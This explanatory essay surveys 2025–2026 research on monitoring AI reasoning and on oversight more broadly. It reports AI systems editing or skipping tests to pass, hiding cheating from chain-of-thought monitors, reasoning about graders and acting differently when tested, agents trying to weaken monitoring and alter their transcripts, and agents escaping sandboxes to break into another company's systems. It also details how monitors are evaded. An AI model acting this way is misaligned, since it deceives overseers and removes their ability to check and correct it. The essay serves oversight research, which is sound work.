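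Commercial pressure mostly pushes the other way, towards models that do more with less text, such as Astra. The experiment also leaves out the time users spend waiting for a small model to finish, which may matter as much to a developer as the few lost points. The evidence for the tradeoff isn't strong either, because the researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the pattern well.

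### Can a model keep something out of its reasoning?

These evaluations mostly measure what models write by default. A monitor is less useful if a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) tested how much control models had.

The researchers used ordinary instructions as a substitute for the ideal study, which would have examined models that had bad goals of their own and wanted to hide them. Their test suite, CoT-Control, contains more than 13,000 tasks. Each one combines a problem from an existing set, such as graduate-level science questions or real software bugs, with an instruction about the reasoning. A model might have to reason in lowercase, avoid certain words relevant to the problem, or add a given word to every sentence. Its score is the share of its reasoning chains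 that follow the instruction.

None of the 13 models did well. Scores for leading models ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 per cent. The models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so they hadn't simply misunderstood. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. An automatic search found some prompts that produced more control, but these worked poorly on new kinds of instruction.

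Larger models scored somewhat higher, but the gains tapered off. Longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning both lowered the scores. One 7-billion-parameter model's score fell more than tenfold as it was trained on mathematics.

Length may have an effect partly because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to slip. If a model obeys an instruction in 99 per cent of its sentences, and each sentence is independent of the others, it has about a 60 per cent chance of writing 50 sentences without a slip, and a chance below 1 per cent of writing 500. This helps an overseer, who may need to see only one slip.

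OpenAI uses the test as an early warning in case models get better at shaping their reasoning. It promised to publish the score for each new leading model, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. The warning came within six months, when Astra scored nearly four times as high as Sol. Astra's score isn't strictly comparable with those from March, because it covered chains of a particular length and length affects the score, but the jump from Sol is too large to dismiss.

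Writing in lowercase is very different from concealing a plan, and a model may control some features of its text much better than others. Tomek Korbak, who worked on the March study, still took Astra's results seriously. The Stack quotes him as "deeply worried" that models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, because monitoring it is central to OpenAI's safety strategy and "has no good substitute now".

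### The British tests of December 2026

The AI Security Institute tests models from several companies before release, whereas OpenAI mostly tests its own. In May 2026 the institute warned that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode. It tracked those foundations and in December published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

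The largest change is in what a model can do without writing anything down. The institute tested this with mathematics problems and estimated how long each would take a student who does well in competitions. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that, without written working, Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it solved problems that would take about 6 minutes.

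An outside estimate is broadly similar. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the figure between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. It cites the institute's own estimate for mathematics as 30 minutes. The exact number is uncertain, partly because Astra did so well on the outside tasks that few were hard enough to show its limit. The same group had forecast that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade, so Astra is years ahead. It improved most clearly on tasks that need several steps in sequence, which used to require models to write out their reasoning.

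An overseer can no longer assume that a model will write out its reasoning when a problem has several dependent steps, whether the cause is better pretraining or a change in architecture. But a model that can solve a 40-minute mathematics problem without written reasoning can't necessarily carry out 40 minutes of sabotage that way. Sabotage usually involves finding things out along the way, so the model can't work it all out internally before it starts.

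The institute also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. This is to be expected, since longer reasoning gives a model more chances to slip. The models were following explicit instructions, and according to 凤凰网 the report has no data on how often they leave things out in ordinary use.

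The institute still considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

Some evidence also comes from outside deliberate tests. OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to alter their own records and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents described these attempts openly in their chain of thought, so reading it revealed serious misconduct. METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with the reasoning. Google DeepMind, meanwhile, acknowledges that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions.

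Many models now also reason about whether someone is testing them. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Models may therefore behave differently in tests than they do elsewhere, and may write a different amount of reasoning for a monitor to read.

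### When a model reasons about its graders

An overseer who recognises such a remark can at least treat the test result with caution, but recognising one was harder than it sounds with o3. The saved copies of that model, which provided the best evidence of semantic drift, also show how drift can mislead a monitor.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied those copies for what they call metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario the model has been given. In one scenario, the model records plant readings above a permitted limit and comes under pressure to falsify the log. It is metagaming if it reasons about how a program will score its reply, but not if it reasons about what the plant manager will do.

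Metagaming increased as o3 went through reinforcement learning, on tests of ability as well as tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Explicit remarks about being in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent of samples on the alignment tests but stayed at zero on the tests of ability. In the scenario with the log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so the increase wasn't just a result of the model writing more.

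During the same training, words such as "watchers" and "aggregator" came to refer more often to whatever was watching or scoring the model. Comparing a model's word frequencies with those of ordinary web text easily finds words it uses unusually often, such as "illusions", but is much less useful for finding everyday words used in a new sense.

This can distort a measurement. Suppose an early version of a model thinks about its grader in 100 of 1,000 chains, always in plain words. A monitor that understands only the plain words finds all 100. A later version thinks about its grader in 300 of 1,000 chains, but in 200 of them it writes only about "the aggregator". The monitor finds 100 again and reports no change, although the behaviour has tripled. Flagging every use of "aggregator" would catch the missed chains but raise a false alarm whenever a task involves a real aggregator.

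### Did the model believe it was in a test?

Even when the researchers could tell that o3 was thinking about its graders, they often couldn't tell whether it believed it was in a test, partly, again, because of its word choice. In one chain from the scenario with the log, the model referred to "the evaluation" and soon after to "the training environment", as if they were the same thing. Elsewhere it used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. It could also switch back and forth between stated beliefs within a single chain, so a reader could reach either conclusion depending on which sentence they picked.

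Another scenario suggests that vocabulary is only part of the problem. The model is told that it is being evaluated. In one version, it is also told that scoring above a certain threshold will stop its developers from deploying it, which gives it a reason to do badly on purpose. In the other version, scoring below the threshold will stop deployment. Under many different definitions, "awareness of evaluation" rose significantly during training, but only in the version that gave the model a reason to do badly.

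The model had the same information about being in an evaluation in both versions, so a difference in belief is an unlikely explanation. It seems to have mentioned the evaluation when that was relevant to its choice. Consistent with this, the model became more inclined to talk about tests over the same stretch of training, but it did not get significantly better at telling them from real interactions when researchers asked it to afterwards.

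The researchers also tried to settle the question by pushing the model's activations along a direction meant to separate evaluation from deployment. The results were mixed, and in some tests misaligned actions disappeared whichever way they pushed. They take this as a sign that this model doesn't use the distinction between evaluation and deployment.

So whether a model thought it was in a test may not have a definite answer. This is a practical problem because developers would like to discount a good result if the model did think so. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest asking instead whether the model is reasoning about oversight at all, wherever it believes it is. A model that behaves well because it might get caught misbehaving is worrying in a test, in training and in real use.

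### A fall with two explanations

OpenAI then gave o3 safety training. In the scenario with the falsified log, metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent of samples in the last version before that training to 2.7 per cent in the released model. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent.

The model may have learned to behave well for the reasons its developers intended, so that it no longer needs to think about its grader. Or it may have learned to stop writing those thoughts down while still acting on them. A monitor would see the same truthful log and the same unremarkable reasoning in both cases. The improvement in behaviour in this scenario is real under both explanations, but a model that behaves well only to satisfy a grader may stop when it concludes that nobody is checking. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which explanation is right.

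The results in the other scenarios are a reason not to assume the better explanation. After safety training, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent on an impossible coding task, where the model can falsely claim success. In the scenario with the threshold, it rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. Safety training evidently didn't teach the model to ignore its graders in general. This doesn't prove the model was hiding anything about the log, since training can work well on one kind of case and badly on another.

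The same doubt applies to low rates of metagaming in real use. Reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, and in about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT. These figures include only cases that the model wrote down, a monitor flagged and a person recognised. In September 2026 OpenAI revised the relevant part of Astra's system card to stress that it measures only *verbalized* metagaming, which is metagaming that appears in the chain of thought.

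The system card also reports that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better. But Astra is less likely to write incriminating things, so if the flags came partly from reading its reasoning, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

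Reading more of the same text won't separate these explanations, so researchers need another source of evidence. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are using the metagaming that models still write down to test other ways of detecting it. They can label the runs in which a model openly says it is thinking about its grader, then check whether a new method picks out those runs. If the model later stops mentioning its grader but the method still detects metagaming, they will have a reason to think that the model is still doing it and has only stopped writing it down.

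## What happens when the reasoning itself is trained

Developers mostly try not to penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, even when it writes that it plans to disable a test. A model can satisfy a penalty on bad plans by no longer making them, but also by making them without writing them down. However, if the reasoning is left out of the reward, its language may drift, as R1-Zero's did. DeepSeek then rewarded R1-Zero's successor for keeping to one language.

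### A weak monitor for a strong model

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues described in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* how they monitored a new reasoning model during training. The model was from the same family as o1 and o3-mini and was better than either at hard reasoning. It had to add features to existing code so that all the tests passed. They used GPT-4o, which was much weaker at programming, as the monitor and prompted it to look for signs that the model had got round the tests.

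During training, the model learned two cheats that worked on almost every task. One exploited a bug to quit before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the testing software skip tests. Both left a recognisable string in the code, so the researchers could find them with a text search and count how many the monitor had caught.

| What GPT-4o could read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both together |
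|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and final outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| The same, plus the chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The extra detection added few false alarms. With either monitor, about four in five flags matched one of the two cheats, and some of the rest were for other cheats. In one, the model wrote that the tests checked only one function, that a real solution would be hard, and that it could "fudge" the function to always return true. Nobody knows how many of these one-off cheats the monitor missed, so the 95 per cent figure applies only to the two simple cheats that a text search can find.

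### Putting the monitor in the reward

For their next experiment, Baker and colleagues used a less advanced model and deliberately left it able to edit the tests, although the prompt told it not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one when they undid the model's changes to the tests. This time GPT-4o, the monitor, read only the chain of thought. Under an ordinary outcome reward, the model cheated more and more, and its chain of thought showed this so plainly that by halfway through training the monitor caught nearly every case.

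The researchers then changed the reward so that the model had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. The model trained this way solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than the first model. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. Typically, the model considers a few strategies in its chain of thought, mentions some files to check, and then edits a test so that the test can't fail.

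OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) summarises this as penalising "bad thoughts" making models "hide their intent". The result doesn't require a decision to deceive, although that wording suggests one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes 100 attempts at a task. It solves the task honestly in 20, cheats openly in 50, cheats without mentioning it in 10, and fails in 20. With the monitor in the reward, the honest solutions and silent cheats each earn 1 and everything else earns 0, so the baseline (the average reward) is 0.3. Each honest solution and each silent cheat then gets a multiplier of +0.7, and each open cheat gets −0.3. Training therefore reinforces each honest solution and each silent cheat equally, and which behaviour grows faster depends on which is easier to repeat. Cheating by editing a test can be easier to repeat because it works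 however difficult the problem is.

The researchers also tried using the monitor only to filter finished attempts. If it flagged an attempt, the model tried again, up to 32 times. Early in training, the model trained against the monitor did better than the ordinary model even with this filter, since it produced more honest solutions without producing more cheats. About a quarter of the way through, the rate at which its cheats got past the filter began to climb quickly, while the ordinary model's rate stayed low. By the middle of training, the ordinary model often failed to produce anything the monitor would accept in 32 attempts, which uses a lot of compute but is a failure the developer can see.

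A developer who knew when silent cheating was about to take off could stop just before it and keep the gains. Baker and colleagues could see the moment because they had built a task in which a program could detect the cheating. Developers rarely have such a measure, so the researchers recommend keeping strong training pressure off the reasoning altogether and accepting what they call a monitorability tax, which might mean deploying a slightly less capable model or paying more to run it. (OpenAI later used the same phrase for the cost of switching to a smaller model.)

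Concealment would often be harder than it was in this experiment. A monitor that could also see the model's actions would have noticed the edited test, and a model may need to write out its reasoning to plan a more complicated cheat. But models can now do far more without written reasoning than they could in early 2025.

Anthropic got a milder version of the same effect without any training. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, it took records of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably caught and asked the model to rewrite them to look less suspicious. When the model had one attempt, none of the hacks fell below the level at which Anthropic would have treated them as a severe problem. When it had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between them, about 40 per cent did. Anthropic calls the second test unrealistically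 harsh because the company doesn't train against this monitor, though the test might be too lenient for a developer that does train against its monitor.

### Pressure that arrives through the answer

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that training can produce reasoning that conceals bad behaviour even when penalties apply only to what the model finally says or does and the monitor never sees the reasoning. The paper describes two ways this can happen.

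The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalise and start producing safe-looking reasoning too.

The other route follows from how reinforcement learning assigns credit. The reward may not depend directly on the reasoning, but each answer depends on the reasoning before it. Suppose that when a coding model writes "I'll switch this test off" in its reasoning, its final message discloses this 60 per cent of the time. When it writes "I'll tidy up the tests" instead, the final message discloses the change only 10 per cent of the time. If the output monitor withholds a reward of 1 after each disclosure, the explicit wording receives 0.4 on average and the bland wording 0.9. If the two are equally common, the baseline is 0.65, and training pushes the model towards the bland wording even though no grader has read the reasoning.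 "Anyway" in the coat question spread only because it accompanied success. Here the bland wording raises the reward by making disclosure less likely, so the pressure doesn't average out over many questions.

The paper introduces a remedy for each route. The remedies improved either monitorability or task performance over ordinary training without reducing the other. If that holds for larger models, developers can avoid part of the monitorability tax by training more carefully.

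Penalizing a model for drifting from the starting model during reinforcement learning, which developers do for other reasons, may also make its reasoning less candid. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the AI Security Institute, told models about flaws in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these flaws, but the models learned to do so during reinforcement learning. The reasoning matched what the model then did in a run without the penalty, but not in a run with it.

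This is only a pair of runs, but there is a plausible explanation. The starting model would rarely announce that it was about to break an instruction, so the penalty discourages such announcements. It discourages the cheat too, but the cheat earns a reward and the announcement doesn't. A developer who strengthened the penalty to stop words like "watchers" from drifting might therefore get plainer English but less honest reasoning.

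### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Some researchers have tried training the reasoning to be more informative, which is a different aim from making it look good. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward the model when its reasoning and its answer have high mutual information. This measures how much reading the chain reduces a reader's uncertainty about the answer, given the question. For one question *x*, the model writes *K* chains (16 in their experiments). The score for a chain *z* that led to the answer *y* is

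> *Î* = log π(*y* | *x*, *z*) − log [ (1/*K*) × Σ π(*y* | *x*, *z*ₖ) ]

The first term is the log of the probability that the model gives its answer after this chain. The second uses the average probability of the same answer after all *K* chains. The score is high if this chain made the answer much more likely than the others did. The researchers divide the score by the length of the answer so that padding the answer doesn't raise it. They then scale the result, cap it and add it to the task reward.

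For example, the model might write only four chains for the coat question with the professor's note. In three of them it correctly works out 80 pounds, and in the fourth it argues for 84. The probability that it then answers C is 0.1 after each of the first three chains and 0.9 after the fourth. The average is 0.3, so an answer of C after the fourth chain scores log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the model had also worked out 80 in the fourth chain and then answered C regardless, all four probabilities would be 0.1 and the score would be 0, so the objective gives no credit when the model's answer ignores its reasoning.

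One of their test environments created that incentive. The model answered hard mathematics questions, and the grader accepted either the right answer or any negative number. A monitor read the reasoning, and its verdict was part of the reward. On a problem about melting snowballs, a 7-billion-parameter model trained without the new term reasoned sensibly towards one half but answered −50, and the monitor passed it as genuine. A model trained with the term also reasoned towards one half, and gave that as its answer. The right answer was one fifth, so this model was wrong too, but anyone reading its reasoning would have expected the answer it gave.

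Anwar and colleagues report that, across several environments, the objective kept reasoning monitorable even when the model was also being trained against a monitor, and could restore monitorability that earlier training had damaged. It could also perform as well as a method that rewards a chain of thought whenever the monitor reaches the right verdict. Unlike that method, it doesn't require developers to already know which runs involved cheating.

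A chain can help a monitor only if it has some mutual information with the answer, but having some doesn't guarantee that it helps. If *A* is the thing an overseer wants to know, such as whether a program cheats its tests, then the information divides into two parts:

> *I*(answer; chain | question) = *I*(*A*; chain | question) + *I*(answer; chain | question, *A*)

An overseer needs to know whether a program cheats, but the objective rewards the chain for everything it reveals about the program. A chain can therefore earn more reward by revealing what the program will call its variables, even if it reveals nothing about cheating. In the extreme, a chain could copy out the answer in advance, though the researchers didn't see this happen.

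The formula also uses the model's own probabilities, so a chain can score well even if no one else can read it. The lantern chain would score well if the model knew what "lantern" meant. The false claim of a net rise of 5 per cent would score about as well as an honest statement that the professor's note determined the answer, because C follows predictably from both. The objective can therefore tie a model's answers to its stated reasons even when those aren't its real reasons.

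### When Claude's reasoning reached the graders

Anthropic says it doesn't train Claude against monitors that read its reasoning, but its April report lists two exceptions. It had filtered some of the example data from earlier models using tools that could read the chains of thought. A technical error had also given the code that calculates rewards access to the reasoning in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the code included preference models, which could have rewarded reasoning for sounding good. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

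A later Anthropic report, from August 2026, gave revised estimates for more models. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes them and treats them as lower bounds:

| Model | Training episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

Anthropic also said that it had believed it had removed almost all the leaks, then found more. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* estimates that reading 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have exposed the largest error. If 8 per cent of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random ones are all unaffected is about 1 in 4,000. An earlier error in Opus 4.6 touched fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes,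 and the same check would have missed it about 99 per cent of the time. To find errors like that, a developer could automatically change only the reasoning in many episodes and see whether the reward changes.

OpenAI has also accidentally graded reasoning during training. Its staff built a system to detect this and found that it had happened with several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it involved about 1.5 per cent of the affected stage. They found no measurable effect on the rewards or on their monitorability score. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research says this removed about 80 per cent of its concern.

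The remaining concern is that training could suppress rare but important statements. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 1 in 1,000 of its chains, and the grader penalises only those chains. With 1.5 per cent of episodes exposed, the penalty would fall on about 15 episodes in a million, far too few to show up in an average. But reinforcement learning runs are so large that these penalties might still teach the model not to mention the wish. Redwood puts the chance of this sort of outcome at perhaps 3 per cent.

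Nobody knows how much the leaks changed Claude. In April, Anthropic said it couldn't tell. By August, according to Mowshowitz, it believed the leaks had made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task unnoticed, although it saw no sign of less faithful reasoning. Redwood doubts that the leaks are the main reason Claude leaves things out of its reasoning. It guesses that Claude doesn't distinguish sharply between its reasoning and its answers, and sometimes thinks in the answer, so ordinary training on answers also affects the reasoning. This would be another example of the generalisation route, which can operate without anyone making a mistake.

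A readable chain of thought from Claude may contain nothing alarming because the model had no alarming thoughts, or because training taught it to leave them out.

When Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model did as well as before, so it wasn't storing intermediate results in a code that depended on the exact wording. From this and similar evidence, Anthropic concludes that if a topic doesn't appear legibly in the reasoning, the model is probably not using the written text to think about it, and any thinking it does about that topic must fit within its forward passes. This conclusion is only about what the model can do covertly. Anthropic says it has "little confidence" that any leading model gives a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning.

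### Reasoning that nobody could write

Developers can also shape a model's reasoning by writing examples of it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate examples, which can include chains of thought like those that DeepSeek's annotators rewrote for R1. Nobody would know how to write a chain of thought for a model that reasoned in internal vectors, or in words whose meanings had drifted far enough from ordinary usage.

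The main concern in *How will we do SFT on models with opaque reasoning?* is that opaque reasoning would do more harm to the training that keeps a model under control than to the training that makes it more capable. One use of control training is to get full effort from a model that deliberately underperforms. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model does, so such a model could resist it by never trying the behaviour its developers want. Imitation training avoids this problem because the developers supply the behaviour.

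The post considers several substitutes, all with weaknesses. A developer could train on examples with no reasoning at all, but what the model learned might not carry over to cases where it does reason. The developer could also let the model produce its own opaque reasoning and attach a good answer from elsewhere, but the answer wouldn't follow from the reasoning, which would make training inefficient and might damage the model. Slightly editing the model's own answer seems more promising, since the result stays close to what the model would have said.

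A developer could also train a translator to turn English reasoning into the model's internal form. The author expects such a translation to lose too much. One commenter is more hopeful, provided the translator has enough text. The commenter estimates that expressing a single internal vector might take about a thousand tokens. The author replied that people sometimes think in images or have intuitions they can't put into words, and that there may be no human words for some of what a model computes.

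Another commenter thought the post overstated the loss, and got the author to concede that developers typically train models on mathematics by checking only the answers. The commenter made a similar point about teaching a model to reason about its developer's written rules. The usual method is to put the rules in the prompt, collect the model's reasoning and answers, and train the model to produce them without the rules. In the commenter's experiments, 80 to 90 per cent of the chains mentioned the relevant rules without any selection. Discarding the rest mainly made the habit more robust. A model trained on unfiltered single exchanges might mention a relevant rule about half the time in longer conversations, compared with 90 per cent if the developer had filtered the examples.

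If the reasoning were opaque, the developer could still run most of that procedure and keep the examples with good answers, but couldn't discard those in which the model had reached a good answer for a bad reason.

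## Oversight when the reasoning text cannot be relied on

Somebody has to decide whether a model is safe to use even when its reasoning text is missing, misleading or unreadable. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report released in May by the AI Security Institute, examines what those decisions currently rest on. It draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, universities and non-governmental organisations. It concludes that oversight depends on properties that today's models happen to have, such as reasoning in English, and that many of these will probably erode unless somebody intervenes.

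The report divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it during training and use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Suppose a company's AI agent deletes a folder of backups. An auditor could have staged that situation before release, with evidence of the agent's mistakes in the folder. If the agent left the folder alone, the auditor would want to know whether it had noticed the staging, and for now its reasoning often reveals this. The deletion command looks the same whatever the agent's reason, but a monitor that sees it run has to tell a routine clear-out from a cover-up. An investigator has to find out whether the agent misread its instructions or meant to destroy evidence, because the remedies are different.

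In an informal note, Taylor describes current oversight as "Not great, not terrible". Overseers can usually catch deliberate misbehaviour, either from the model's reasoning or from its own admission. They do much worse when a model has a flaw it isn't aware of, such as a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. Readable reasoning helps little with such flaws because the model can't report them.

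The institute lists more than twenty ways oversight could degrade and gives its own judgement of how likely and how severe each one is. It uses "likely" to mean a 55 to 75 per cent chance of happening before AI fully automates AI research.

### A break-in without a monitor

In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the chain-of-thought monitor that OpenAI has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

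The physicist Barak Shoshany cited the incident as proof that containment and monitoring don't work. Henry replies that nobody had tried the monitoring. That seems right, although the sandboxes did fail. In *Red Alert* (2026), Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, cites OpenAI's admission as a reason not to adopt techniques that make monitoring harder.

OpenAI had described a nearly complete monitoring system four months earlier, which is puzzling. According to miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, the system covered about 99.9 per cent of internal coding traffic and reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end. Perhaps a benchmark run didn't count as coding traffic. Anyone relying on a coverage figure needs to know what the total leaves out. A review after the session also comes too late if one session can last for days.

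METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning. The agents had researched how to alter or delete these transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small alterations in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful alterations.

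The investigators had little to check the transcripts against. Henry points out that METR's 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. *Loss of Oversight* had recommended in May that developers keep logs good enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour, but investigators also need the model to rerun an incident.

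### Judging a model by its actions

A monitor can look only at what the model does. This works well when an action is obviously harmful, such as sending a customer database to an unknown address, but badly when the action could be innocent. That is why GPT-4o caught far more of the coding cheats in OpenAI's experiment when it could also read the chain of thought. Taylor and colleagues call action-only monitoring a floor for oversight and don't think it is enough by itself.

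Developers can raise that floor with control protocols, which restrict what a model can do in case it is untrustworthy. A system might block a suspicious command, undo it afterwards, or discard it and have the model generate another. None of these steps requires knowing the model's motive. If the company kept a second copy of its backups, it could restore the folder whether the deletion was a mistake or a cover-up. But it couldn't take back data the agent had already published, and a model could spread a hidden flaw over fifty edits that each look harmless. The experts disagreed about whether action monitoring and control will be enough to prevent harm, according to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report.

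A model's behaviour before release is weaker evidence than it used to be, because the model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that this undermines the basis of evaluations, and that it becomes harder to detect as models get better at hiding that they have recognised the test. Auditors often use honeypots, which are scenarios that give a model an apparent opportunity to misbehave, but the institute's experts disagreed about how informative the results are. Misbehaviour in a honeypot is evidence of a problem, whereas a model that doesn't misbehave might be well behaved or might have recognised the test.

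Auditors can also read only a limited amount of text. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of recent research, describes a study in which audits before release caught models that sabotaged work openly, but only when people read the transcripts. Automated auditors alone missed subtler sabotage.

Much of what agents do today takes the form of text that an overseer can read, such as written notes and messages to each other in English. *Loss of Oversight* warns that future agents may store memories as vectors or keep changing their weights while in use. If the weights keep changing, an audit done before release would no longer describe the model in use a month later.

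### Reading the activations

The simplest way to look inside a model is with a linear probe, which turns the activations at some layer into a score:

> score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the list of activations, and a developer finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* from labelled examples, such as runs in which an agent did or didn't later delete something it shouldn't have. A high score means the current run resembles the bad examples. The probe adds very little computation because the network computes *h* anyway, and it works whether or not the model writes anything down.

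Some developers already use probes in their products. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that combining probes with ordinary classifiers greatly reduced the cost and error rate of systems that guard against misuse. Misuse is a favourable case for probes because thousands of examples of forbidden requests are easy to write, while real examples of a model planning to deceive its developer are much scarcer.

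*Rogue AI Agents* reports that a probe can detect signals inside models associated with risky tool calls, such as changes to passwords or account permissions, before the agent acts. A monitor might therefore have time to stop the agent. The post notes two possible problems. The probe may partly be detecting words already in the context, so it could respond to a request to reset a password without detecting anything about the agent's plans. And if a developer blocks actions whenever the probe fires, models may learn to evade it, much as OpenAI's coding model did when its reward included a CoT monitor.

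An experimenter could test the first doubt by giving an agent two tasks that mention backups in the same words, one where deleting them is routine and one where it would hide a mistake, and checking whether the probe distinguishes the two. The second doubt is harder to address, and it is one reason *Loss of Oversight* recommends that developers leave their most informative evidence out of training.

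Probes also depend on written reasoning, because whoever labels their training examples has to know what the model was doing, and the easiest way to find out is to read what it wrote. As models write less down, good labels will get harder to collect. Taylor also wants researchers to measure whether concepts inside a network shift during reinforcement learning, since a probe fitted before that training might fail after it.

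Anthropic's Jacobian lens, a more ambitious tool, has a different limit. A later issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes the idea behind it, which is that a small workspace holds the concepts a model can report on and everything else runs automatically outside it. A deliberate plan to hide a mistake would probably pass through the workspace, but a well-practised bias, like the loan model's preference for Canadians, might not, so the lens could miss it.

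Taylor and colleagues call these methods a promising backstop that isn't yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote more bluntly, in a passage Henry quotes, that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". Those behaviours include long chains of thought and agents in complex environments, which covers most of what happened at Hugging Face.

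Developers can also try to create new evidence by training models to confess what they did wrong. Many of the experts thought that with enough effort this could become a central part of oversight. But a developer can reward only the confessions it knows how to check, and nobody knows whether a model trained this way would be honest about misconduct its developer can't detect.

### Limits that work without reading the model

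James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist who directs the university's Berkman Klein Center, thinks oversight should be based on something other than the model's language. In *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (2026), he starts from the fact that a language model computes with numbers. It converts words to numbers at the beginning and numbers back to words at the end, and both conversions lose information, so the words may always fail to represent the computation. He therefore argues that safeguards based on a model's language "can never be completely sound".

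In computer security, a safeguard is sound, roughly, if it never misses a violation of the rule it enforces. The argument applies to CoT monitoring and to asking a model to criticise its own work. It also applies to probes for features that people define in words, so monitoring the activations instead of the text wouldn't avoid it.

Mickens wants sandboxes whose guarantees hold whatever the model is thinking, and suggests taint tracking as a promising way to build them. The system marks all data that comes from the model, along with anything computed from that data. A rule written in advance lists the parts of the system that marked data must never influence. Suppose the model writes a list of folders to a file, and a maintenance script later tries to delete those folders. If they include backups that the rule protects, the system blocks the deletion because the list came from the model,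 whether or not the model meant any harm or reasoned in English.

The hard part of taint tracking is writing the rule. A company that uses an agent to write code wants its backups to include that code, so the rule can't bar the model from ever influencing the backups. It would have to let the system add new copies and stop the agent from altering old ones. The code must also reach real users to be useful, and any flaw hidden in it would reach them too. Taint tracking can't stop bad advice from persuading a person. It also doesn't show whether the model is trustworthy, so it can't help an auditor decide whether to give the model more freedom.

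Mickens's other proposals include stronger virtualisation, which runs the model's programs on a simulated computer separate from the real one, and outside audits of how companies configure their sandboxes. Mickens says these measures would have mitigated the recent escapes. The case for outside audits looks good. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the interviewer notes that Anthropic blamed its own incident on human error involving an evaluation partner, and an outside auditor might have caught that sort of error. Mickens finds it hard to say how plausible the companies' explanations are, but commends the companies for publishing reports at all.

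### What imperfect evidence is worth

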